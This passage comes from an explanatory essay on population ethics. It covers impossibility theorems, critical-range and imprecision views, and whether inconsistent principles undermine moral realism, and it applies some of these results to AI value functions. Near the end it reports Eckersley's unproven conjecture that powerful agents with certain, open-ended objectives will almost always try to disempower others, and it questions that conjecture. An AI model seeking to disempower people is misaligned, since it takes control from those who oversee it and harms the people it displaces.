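FROBO could instead include its uncertainty about the blockade in the scores. Suppose there is an even chance that the blockade will end soon, in which case saving the insulin will achieve nothing. The left room's expected scores are then 0.5 under act utilitarianism and 2 under two-level utilitarianism. If FROBO's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively in both rooms, the left room totals 1.1 and the right room 1.2. FROBO still saves the patient, but this doesn't violate weak Pareto because two-level utilitarianism now ranks the right room higher. FROBO gets this result by changing its estimate of the consequences, without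 changing its confidence in either theory.

Some contextual factors concern which options are available rather than uncertainty about facts. Szabo and Modgil also describe a self-driving car in a narrow tunnel that can avoid killing three pedestrians only by crashing into the wall and probably killing its passenger. People might judge that it should crash. If the tunnel is wider, the car can slide along the wall instead, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that crashing is then no longer strictly required, which should lower the credence in utilitarianism's verdict in favour of crashing. But the wider tunnel only makes a less demanding option available, which is not evidence that utilitarianism is false. A theory can account for this option with an attribute that measures how much more an option demands of someone than the available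 alternatives do. We can then use the same credences for every option, so that when all the theories agree, their shared verdict stands.

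## Incomplete and uncertain moral rankings

A ranking can also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose one life is full of great joys and terrible lows, while another is drab, with little in it but Muzak and potatoes. For some mixes of joys and lows, neither life seems better. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that the two lives can't be equally good either, so they are incomparable. If they were equally good, adding ketchup to the drab life would make it better than the turbulent one, but such a small improvement doesn't seem to be enough.

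### A range of critical levels

A critical-range view scores a population at every critical level in a range. One population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level. On such views, adding a person can produce a population that is neither better nor worse than the original, nor equally good. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga attribute incomparability to the difficulty of deciding what makes a life valuable and the difficulty of comparing different people's welfare.

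With a range from 0 to 5, the populations in the mere addition paradox score as follows:

| Critical level | A: 10 at 100 | A+: 10 at 101, 990 at 1 | Z: 1,000 at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 990 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 970 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 950 | −3,000 | −2,000 |

Z is better than A+ because it scores higher at every critical level. But Z scores higher than A only at critical levels below about 2.02, and A scores higher above that, so A and Z are incomparable. A and A+ are also incomparable. This blocks the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. No number of people at level 3 can be better than A, because at a critical level of 5 each of them lowers their population's score. But A is not better than Z either. It is better than a population of 333 people at level 3, but incomparable with one of 334 or more.

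Arrhenius's sixth theorem does not assume a complete ranking, so the critical-range view must fail some of its conditions. If levels 1 to 4 count as barely worth living, the results are:

| Condition | Critical level 0 | Critical level 5 | Range from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | meets it | meets it | meets it |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | meets it | meets it | meets it |
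| Non-Elitism | meets it | meets it | meets it |
| Weak Non-Sadism | meets it | fails | meets only a "not worse" version |
| Weak Quality Addition | fails | meets it | meets only a "not worse" version |

Weak Non-Sadism requires that there be some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those terrible ones. But at a critical level of 5, adding 526 people at level 3 lowers the score by 1,052, while adding ten people at −100 lowers it by 1,050, so the range view can't rank adding the good lives as at least as good. It does imply that adding them is not worse, because they do better at a critical level of 0. Similarly, adding excellent lives is never worse than adding terrible lives together with any number of drab ones, but it may not be better.

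The weakened conditions are consistent because "not worse than" is not transitive. A+ is not worse than A, and A is not worse than Z, yet A+ is worse than Z. But the weakened conditions leave out much of the original judgement. Most people who reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion think the excellent lives are better than the terrible and drab ones, not just that the two groups are hard to compare.

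### Thornley's objections and his alternative

Lives inside the range can cancel any amount of good or bad, a problem that the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. Suppose all ten people in A fall from 100 to −100, and 667 people at level 3 join them. At a critical level of 0, the new population scores 1,001, one more than A, so A is not better. Thornley strengthens the objection with lives that contain some happiness and nothing bad. If lives at 100 and 3 are like this, A together with 1,001 people at level 3 contains no suffering. It is still not better than ten people at −100, because at a critical level of 5 it scores −1,052 and they score −1,050. If the range is moved below zero, lives of pure suffering can instead cancel the badness of a terrible population.

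The edge of the range also creates a problem. No number of lives at 4.99 is better than one life at 5.01, because at a critical level of 5 only the life at 5.01 has a positive score. Yet a life at 5.01 might contain just one more second of happiness than a life at 4.99, and the larger population might contain a billion times as much happiness in total.

Critical ranges also can't explain the case of the turbulent and drab lives. When two populations are the same size, we subtract the same amount from both. The critical level therefore doesn't affect which one scores higher, so the ranking of equal-sized populations is complete.

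Thornley therefore puts the imprecision inside lives, in the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. A child might have to eat a hundred peas to get some jelly. This may be neither worth doing nor worth avoiding, and taking away one pea need not settle it. In a simple version of his view, the value of a life is

*r* × happiness − (1 − *r*) × suffering,

where *r* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. One population is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every *r* in this range.

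| Life | Happiness | Suffering | Value at *r* = 0.4 | Value at *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Turbulent | 50 | 48 | −8.8 | 10.8 |
| Drab | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

No number of turbulent lives is better than ten excellent ones, because turbulent lives have negative value at *r* = 0.4. But 334 drab lives are better than ten excellent ones at every rate, so the view implies the Repugnant Conclusion for lives with a little happiness and no suffering. Thornley finds this acceptable if we picture such lives correctly. A real person living on potatoes and Muzak would be bored, which is bad, so a life with nothing bad in it would be more like dreamless sleep with the pleasure of one gumdrop.

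The view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, and lives without suffering can no longer cancel what is good about a population, though turbulent lives still can. For example, it implies that a population of ten excellent lives and 114 turbulent ones is not better than a population of ten lives with 100 units of suffering and no happiness. Thornley thinks lives that contain some suffering should be able to have this effect. That is reasonable when they cancel small amounts of good, but harder to accept when the alternative contains only agony.

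### Imprecision between different values

Parfit had already proposed that some comparisons are imprecise even when we know all the facts. Einstein and Bach might be "imprecisely equally great", so that a slightly greater Bach would still not be greater than Einstein. Parfit first thought that a difference in population size made two populations less precisely comparable. After discussions with Arrhenius, he instead attributed the imprecision to conflicts between values, such as the quality of the best things in life and the total quantity of welfare.

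This would block the argument that moves from A to Z through many populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the one before. Parfit can say that each population is only imprecisely as good as the previous one. Since this relation is not transitive, A can still be better than Z. He can then keep only a weakened form of the judgement that enough extra people make up for a slight fall in welfare.

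Parfit treats inequality in a similar way. Suppose some people are at welfare level 101 and others at 95, and everyone could be at 99 instead. Inequality Aversion favours levelling when enough worse-off people gain, so it can imply that the equal population is better. Parfit replies that the two populations are imprecisely equally good because the best lives lose some quality. He admits that this is implausible for such a small loss, but he finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

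*Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* argues that the conflict of values need not arise. The equal population could contain the same art, love and friendship as the unequal one and differ only in spreading pain more evenly. Even a life barely worth living can contain the best things, if sixty splendid years are followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Parfit called a population of such lives Roller-Coaster Z and set aside the questions it raises. If the imprecision he describes doesn't prevent Roller-Coaster Z from being better than A, it doesn't prevent a population of drab lives from being better than A either, because we can choose drab lives that are slightly better than the roller-coaster ones, and by Egalitarian Dominance an equally large population of them is better than Roller-Coaster Z.

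Thornley's view would block this last step because it can leave a drab life and a turbulent one incomparable. But it does so by excluding the roller-coaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion and accepting the drab version, which Parfit most wanted to avoid.

Non-Elitism, the principle that one person's slight loss is acceptable if enough worse-off people each gain at least as much, creates a further problem for Parfit. Even if one such gain is imprecisely comparable with the loss, a million should be enough to outweigh it. If Non-Elitism holds in full, applying it repeatedly implies that the equal population at 99 is better than the unequal one, which restores the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

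Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz have since given the proposal more structure by allowing degrees of incommensurability. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) reply that the revised proposal avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only by giving implausible weight to inequality. It would also imply that a population can be "not worse" than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

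One of the arguments that led Parfit to imprecision may be answerable without it. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out that a series of falling welfare levels need not reach a low level. It can fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, and so on, without ever passing 50. The diminishing value function gives a complete ranking that allows such a series. For any population, some larger and slightly worse-off population is better. But since the multiplier for numbers can't exceed 100 and A scores 956, any population that is better than A and whose members are all equally well off must have a welfare level above 9.56. This answers Parfit's version of the argument, in which the steps can be as small as we like, but not Arrhenius's versions, which fix the size of the steps in advance so that finitely many of them lead from excellent lives to drab ones.

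### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Eckersley applied these theorems to AI, arguing that high-stakes systems should not have a completely ordered objective. His examples are autonomous weapons, tools that assess the risk posed by criminal defendants, and programs that help allocate doctors' time. Any complete ranking would commit such a system to violating some strong moral judgement. Limiting a system to small decisions doesn't remove the problem, because a chain of them can violate the same judgements, and people are often reluctant to question a tool's advice.

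When a human supervisor can't say which of two outcomes is better, current methods treat this as a lack of information or as a sign that the outcomes are about equally good. Eckersley thinks the supervisor is sometimes torn instead between aims that nobody can trade off against each other. An incomplete ranking can represent this conflict.

His first theorem concerns impossibility proofs that form a cycle, with a different condition supporting each step. He calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" if the ranking leaves the relevant outcomes incomparable instead of ranking them in the wrong order. At least two conditions in the cycle must be uncertainly satisfied.

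The orchard example shows why. Gain implies that y is better than x, Equality that z is better than y, and Promise that x is better than z. If Ana and Ben leave only the comparison between x and z undecided, Gain and Equality still imply that z is better than x, so the ranking violates Promise outright. They have to leave a second comparison undecided. The critical-range view weakens exactly two conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem, which is the minimum. But "uncertainly satisfied" is a generous term, because Promise requires x to be better than z, and a ranking that treats them as incomparable doesn't meet that requirement.

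The second theorem concerns probabilities. Suppose a system assigns a probability to each possible complete ranking, and Gain and Equality each fail with probability *p*. Both hold with a probability of at least 1 − 2*p*, and whenever both hold, Promise fails. Reducing *p* therefore makes Promise more likely to fail. The best we can do for all three conditions at once is to set

*p* = 1 − 2*p*,

which gives *p* = 1/3. In a cycle with *n* steps, the equation becomes *p* = 1 − (*n* − 1)*p*, so *p* = 1/*n*. However the system distributes its probabilities, at least one step has a chance of 1/*n* or more of failing.

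This minimum can look small for a long cycle, but the number of conditions is a better guide to the uncertainty we need than the number of steps. The argument that moves from level 100 to level 2 in 98 steps, and then back to the start, has 99 steps, so each could fail with a probability of only about 1 per cent. But the first 98 steps all rest on the same condition, that some larger population one step lower is at least as good, and the last rests on rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion. Every transitive ranking violates one of these two conditions, so at least one of them has a 50 per cent or greater chance of failing.

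### Whether uncertainty removes the inconsistency

We can reach Eckersley's minimum in the orchard case by giving equal probability to the three rankings that different weights produced at the start:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| z, y, x | 1/3 | Promise |
| x, z, y | 1/3 | Gain |
| y, x, z | 1/3 | Equality |

Each condition holds with a probability of 2/3, but the probability that all three hold is zero. Uncertainty about which ranking is correct doesn't remove the inconsistency, because each possible ranking still violates one of the conditions. Incompleteness doesn't remove it either. We can always complete a transitive ranking without reversing any of its verdicts, and every way of completing it violates at least one condition, just as each critical level between 0 and 5 does.

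The conflict returns when the system has to act. If it chooses whichever of two options is more likely to be better, it will choose y over x, z over y and x over z, because the chosen option has a 2/3 probability of being better in each case. The three rankings form the same pattern as those of Condorcet's three voters. If the system averages the three value functions instead, x scores 12, y about 11.9 and z 12.1. This gives a complete ranking, but it violates both Gain and Promise, although each original function violated only one condition.

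Uncertainty can still be the right attitude for someone who thinks one of the conditions is false but doesn't know which. The theorem then limits their confidence, since nobody can consistently be more than two-thirds sure of each of the three conditions. Eckersley also suggests choosing at random among actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, so that a system doesn't always sacrifice the same value. But if the system draws a new ranking for every decision, it may undo its own choices.

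He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second is doubtful if every ranking the agent considers possible favours gaining more control, because uncertainty between those rankings would then not affect its choice.

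Later work on AI considers disagreement between people as well as between principles. Baum and Slavkovik observe that research on value alignment often combines people's judgements, while machine ethics typically combines values. They argue that combining people's judgements only moves the moral problem elsewhere, often where it is harder to see. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single moral objective for a language model can satisfy every cultural group. Their first result holds when no available action is acceptable to everyone. Disagreement about one action isn't enough, because the groups might all accept another. They also consider compromises, which can fail too. Suppose each of three groups gives its favourite action a score of 1 and the other groups' favourites 0.1. A model that chooses each action a third of the time has an expected score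 of 0.4 from every group, so if each group requires at least 0.5, the compromise satisfies none of them. Habib and colleagues recommend letting people give vetoes and incomplete rankings instead of forcing them to pick a winner from each pair, and settling conflicts through explicit procedures.

### Choosing between incomparable options

A natural rule is to permit any option unless a better one is available. If A, A+ and Z are all available, the critical-range view then rules out A+ and permits both A and Z. The rule works for a single choice but can lead to a worse plan over several. If the settlement committee's current plan is Z, it may switch to A, which is not worse, and then to A+, which is not worse than A. It has then exchanged Z for a plan that is worse at every critical level. As with the shortfall rule, the committee can prevent this by remembering the plans it has given up.

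Eckersley lists other possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, searching for a clearly better option and treating the incomparable options as equally good, but admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is a choice too, and if a hospital can't decide which of two patients should have its last bed, leaving the bed empty helps neither. A human supervisor can at least take responsibility for the decision, but may hold the same conflicting principles. Treating A as equally good as both Z and A+ would imply that Z and A+ are equally good, which is false at every critical level.

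These rules matter more if incomparability is common, and greediness can make it very common. For example, a health programme might give a thousand people 10 points of welfare each and also lead to the birth of 6,000 more people at level 3. It would raise the score by 28,000 at a critical level of 0 and lower it by 2,000 at a critical level of 5, so a range from 0 to 5 makes it incomparable with doing nothing. A range from 0 to 4 would make the programme better, since even at 4 it raises the score by 4,000. But then, for any number of excellent lives, a large enough number of lives at 4.5 would be better. Narrowing the range further would leave fewer choices undecided. Narrowing it to a single critical level would leave none undecided, but would violate one of Arrhenius's conditions outright.

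## What inconsistent principles imply about moral truth

Any ranking of populations a designer chooses will violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. Some philosophers draw conclusions about morality itself from this. Jeff McMahan, for example, considers the problems of population ethics a greater challenge to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, than any of the usual arguments in metaethics. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) distinguishes several arguments behind such remarks.

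Arrhenius's own argument is about justification:

1. The theorem shows that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false.
2. A moral theory is justified only if it is consistent.
3. So no moral theory can be justified.

The conclusion follows only if a justified theory must agree with all our considered beliefs. Ranking populations by total welfare, for example, is consistent, although it conflicts with some of those beliefs. Requiring agreement with all of them is too strict, since people in every field revise some of their beliefs in light of others. We need a good reason to give up one belief rather than another. Arrhenius himself presents the conclusion as a threat to overcome, not as his own view.

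### From inconsistent intuitions to scepticism

The sceptical argument goes further:

1. The conditions in the theorem cannot all be true.
2. If they cannot all be true, some of our most trustworthy moral intuitions contradict each other.
3. If those intuitions contradict each other, they are unreliable.
4. If even our most trustworthy moral intuitions are unreliable, so are our moral intuitions in general.
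5. So our moral intuitions are generally unreliable.

Sceptics usually appeal to moral disagreement, or to explanations of where our intuitions come from. This argument needs neither.

Moberger compares the inconsistency between moral principles to an imaginary discovery that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 contradict each other, which would give us reason to distrust all our arithmetic. But some contradictions between convincing beliefs are less damaging. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true, and no amount of checking makes one more convincing than another, yet someone who holds them all is wrong about only one ticket.

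Moberger says the two cases differ because we know in advance that our reasons for expecting a lottery ticket to lose are inconclusive, but we think our reasons for believing that 2 + 2 = 4 are conclusive. A contradiction therefore supports general scepticism only if the beliefs have survived scrutiny, are equally compelling and seem to have conclusive support.

He knows of no theorem in population ethics whose conditions are like this. Arrhenius's third theorem, for instance, assumes that adding some group of excellent lives is always at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living. Many serious philosophers rank populations by total welfare and therefore reject this. If the condition turned out to be false, we would conclude that we had misjudged very large numbers or misunderstood what a life barely worth living is like, but we would not be dumbfounded.

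Moberger also points out that the conditions are general principles about every possible population. A few strange cases could make such a principle false even if it held in all others, much as Newtonian mechanics is false but nearly right about falling apples. We could still trust our judgement when comparing Sweden today with Sweden during the Black Death.

This is a good defence of everyday moral judgements, but it is less reassuring about the principles. If one of five conditions is false, accepting all five is like expecting every ticket to lose in a lottery with five tickets, not a trillion. Physicists can also use a better theory to work out where Newton's goes wrong, but population ethics has no such theory. Without one, a designer who relies on a nearly true condition cannot tell which cases to exclude.

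Moberger also replies that the same reasoning would lead to scepticism about the rest of philosophy. Peter van Inwagen presents the problem of free will as a set of plausible claims that cannot all be true. The claims include that free will is incompatible with determinism, that it is incompatible with indeterminism, that nobody is morally responsible without it, and that some people are morally responsible. Philosophers respond by looking for the false claim rather than distrusting all their intuitions. A sceptic could accept scepticism about philosophy in general, but then the theorems would not show a weakness specific to ethics.

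### No facts for our beliefs to match

The anti-realist argument concerns what exists rather than what we can know:

1. If there are moral facts, they are consistent with each other.
2. No consistent set of facts could match all our considered moral beliefs.
3. So there are no moral facts for those beliefs to match.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion that at least one of our beliefs is false. A realist can accept this, because realism does not imply that we are right about everything.

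The philosopher Shelly Kagan put the anti-realist thought differently in a letter to Temkin, writing that if morality is just a tool, the best tool might be an inconsistent one. Neither Kagan nor Temkin was prepared to abandon realism for this reason.

Arrhenius suggests that the theorems might support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are emotions or desire-like attitudes, not beliefs. Conflicting attitudes need not involve a logical error. They cause trouble when we cannot act on all of them, but the populations in the theorems are so remote from real life that this hardly matters. Moberger replies that this is close to wishful thinking, because a view that would give us less to worry about is not thereby more likely to be true. Puzzles about teleportation and personal identity are just as remote, but they do not show that our judgements about who is who are emotions.

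Non-cognitivism would not help a designer, because the proofs show that no ranking meets all the conditions, whether our reasons for wanting those conditions are beliefs or attitudes.

### The first-order argument for error theory

According to moral error theory, moral judgements aim at truth but none is true. Error theorists usually argue that morality presupposes something that does not exist, such as reasons for action that apply to people regardless of what they want. Cowie's *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* (2022) avoids such metaphysical claims and argues from ordinary moral propositions that contradict each other.

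His precedent is Henry Sidgwick, who concluded in 1874 that egoism and utilitarianism rest on equally self-evident principles. One tells each person to pursue their own good and the other tells them to promote everyone's. Sidgwick feared that unless someone could overcome this contradiction, the "Cosmos of Duty" would be reduced to chaos. Cowie replaces Sidgwick's two principles with the conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem:

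1. If the conditions are not all true, no moral proposition is true.
2. The conditions are inconsistent, so they are not all true.
3. So no moral proposition is true.

The argument depends on its first premise, and Cowie rejects two defences of it. The first is that the conditions are so secure that anyone who doesn't know them knows nothing about morality. Cowie objects that this would show only that we lack moral knowledge, not that there are no moral truths. The second is that the conditions explain all other moral truths. Cowie thinks they are too specific for that, and that even if they did explain the others, discovering a mistake in them would be a reason to revise morality, not to abandon it.

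He therefore suggests that the conditions are conceptual truths, which hold because of what goodness is, just as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau proposed in 2014 that some substantive moral claims are also conceptual truths, such as the claim that there is always something wrong with humiliating people simply for pleasure. Someone who denied this would baffle anyone who understood the word "wrong".

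Cowie thinks that Egalitarian Dominance belongs on the same list and that the other conditions are good candidates. If they all belong there, nothing can be better than anything else unless all five conditions hold. Since they cannot all hold, nothing would then be better than anything else, just as nothing is a round square.

The obvious reply is to reject one of the conditions. Cowie answers that it is extremely hard to deny Egalitarian Dominance, which says that one equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. He is not sure that denying this is any less counterintuitive than error theory. But Egalitarian Dominance is the hardest condition to give up, and the reply works with any of them. As Moberger observes, a total value function violates Weak Quality Addition and an average one violates Weak Non-Sadism. Many people find these views implausible,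 but nobody thinks that their supporters have failed to understand the word "good". This objection seems decisive, because the argument needs all five conditions to be conceptual truths.

Moberger adds that error theory implies there is nothing wrong with torturing people for fun, which is much stranger than anything the value functions imply. If a theory about moral concepts leads to this conclusion, we have more reason to doubt the theory. Cowie presents his argument as conditional and accepts that it may threaten only claims about the goodness of outcomes, not all of morality.

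He also considers replacing goodness with a new concept, goodness*, defined so that only a consistent set of conditions applies to it. He doubts that this solves the problem but finds it hard to say why. Designing a value function is very similar, because the designer can stipulate what the scores measure. But people who care about goodness can reasonably ask why they should follow goodness* when the two differ.

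### Ethics without a single correct system

Someone can reject all these arguments and still doubt that moral principles will fit into one system. Supporters of moral indefinability hold that no theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while being simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices. In their view, moral intuitions evolved to help our ancestors coordinate, under selection pressures that sometimes conflicted, so we should not expect these intuitions to be consistent in cases involving trillions of hypothetical lives. Concepts such as welfare may also lack sharp boundaries, as "table" and "desk" do.

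These points help explain why our intuitions conflict, but they don't show that there is no correct answer. Our sense of number also evolved and is unreliable for large numbers, yet arithmetic is exact. The view therefore appeals more to people who think moral claims are closer to tastes than to facts.

If this view is right, a designer may leave some comparisons unranked, use a rough idea of welfare without expecting to perfect it, or aim for more of what is good without trying to maximise any precise measure of it. The designer may even use different principles for different scales, with an arbitrary boundary between them.

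That last permission is risky for a value function. Suppose a designer ranks populations of up to 1,000 people by total welfare and larger ones by average welfare. If everyone has a welfare level of 50, a population of 1,000 scores 50,000 and a population of 1,001 scores 50. If the function compares these scores directly, it treats adding one person as a huge loss. If the designer instead rules out comparisons across the boundary, the function cannot guide the decision about whether to add that person.

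### Choosing which condition to drop

A designer who needs a complete ranking has to reject a condition. Moberger's discussion suggests looking for one that is clearly less compelling than the others and is supported by different considerations, so that rejecting it does not undermine them. The remaining conditions then become premises in a valid argument against the rejected one.

Suppose we start out 95 per cent sure of each of four conditions and 80 per cent sure of a fifth, and treat them as independent. When we learn that they cannot all be true, our confidence should fall to about 86 per cent in each of the four and 43 per cent in the fifth. If we had been 95 per cent sure of each of the five, our confidence in each would fall to about 78 per cent, and we would have no reason to doubt one more than the others. Independence is questionable, though, because General Non-Extreme Priority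 and Non-Elitism both rely on the same kind of trade-off between people. Doubt about one should therefore make us less sure of the other.

The condition usually proposed for rejection is the one that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. As Arrhenius noted in *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009), all the earlier impossibility results about populations included such a condition. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber et al. (2021), a group of 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, agree that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Some hold this because they think the conclusion is true, some because they are unsure but think it would matter little if it were, and others because they doubt that it makes sense. The group takes no position on whether avoiding it is desirable.

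Moberger treats their statement as a rejection of the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. This goes too far, because someone can think a theory need not meet a condition without thinking the condition is false. The statement does show that many experts do not find the condition conclusive, which is all Moberger needs for his reply to the sceptic.

Some readers found the statement useful as a collection of reasons for doubt, while others thought it would have little effect because it offered no positive alternative. Some also reject the idea that every plausible theory has some repugnant implication of this kind. Supporters of minimalist views, on which good things cannot offset bad ones, say their theories avoid the worst of these implications. But these views must reject General Non-Extreme Priority.

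The conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem rule out only the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to escape the theorem. Nor is it enough to say that people are bad at imagining large numbers. If we cannot judge an enormous population of drab lives, we may be no better at judging whether an enormous number of gains makes up for a loss, and the other conditions depend on such judgements.

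### Whether the theorems matter for policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has said that the choice between promoting total and average welfare will greatly affect conclusions about climate policy. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) doubt this because the theories may agree about the options governments actually have. Suppose the fastest feasible cut in emissions would raise both average welfare and the number of future people. Total and average value functions would then both rank it above a slower cut, even if they differed on how much worse the slower cut would be.

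In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) add that population size changes too slowly to matter much for this decision. Even if birth and death rates everywhere moved to replacement levels immediately, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower.

Budolfson and Spears also argue that average and total value functions differ less on population growth than people assume, because the average includes everyone who has ever lived. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived at welfare level 10, and the future could contain either 10 billion people at 50 or 20 billion at 45. The larger future has more total welfare and a higher average over all time, about 15.8 against 13.6. The two functions agree here only because future people are better off than past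 people, which Budolfson and Spears think the historical evidence supports.

For cases where the theories still disagree, they suggest a family of value functions,

V = *n*^*α* × (average − *c*),

where *n* is the number of people, *c* is a critical level and *α* is between 0 and 1. With *c* at 0, this ranks populations by average welfare if *α* is 0 and by total welfare if *α* is 1. Suppose one policy would lead to 10 billion people at 50 and another to 12 billion at 45. If *c* is 0, the second is better when *α* is above about 0.58. If *α* is 1, the second is better when *c* is below 20. A government can then see exactly which moral assumptions its decision depends on, as it already does when it tests a climate policy under different rates for discounting the future.

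Arrhenius and colleagues also consider restricting the conditions to populations of realistic size. A value function can add up welfare for populations below some limit and give progressively less weight to people beyond it. Such a function satisfies restricted versions of the conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem and still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

How much this helps depends on the limit. They consider a limit of 10⁵⁸ people, an estimate of how many simulated human lives the energy in the universe could support. If an excellent life is at least 100 times as good as a drab one, some population of drab lives within the limit can still outrank almost 10⁵⁶ excellent lives. Anyone who objected to Parfit's original example will object to this too. If the limit were 100 billion people and an excellent life were exactly 100 times as good, no drab population within it could outrank more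 than a billion excellent lives, so none could outrank Parfit's ten billion.

The case for setting the theorems aside is strongest for climate policy, where there are few feasible options and the same one is best under most theories. The case is weaker for policies that affect animals, because Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that changing conditions may alter the number of animals more than their average welfare. If so, total and average value functions could rank those policies very differently. The case does not apply to the conflict between small gains to many people and large losses to a few. A health service with a fixed budget faces that conflict even if its choices don't affect who will be born.
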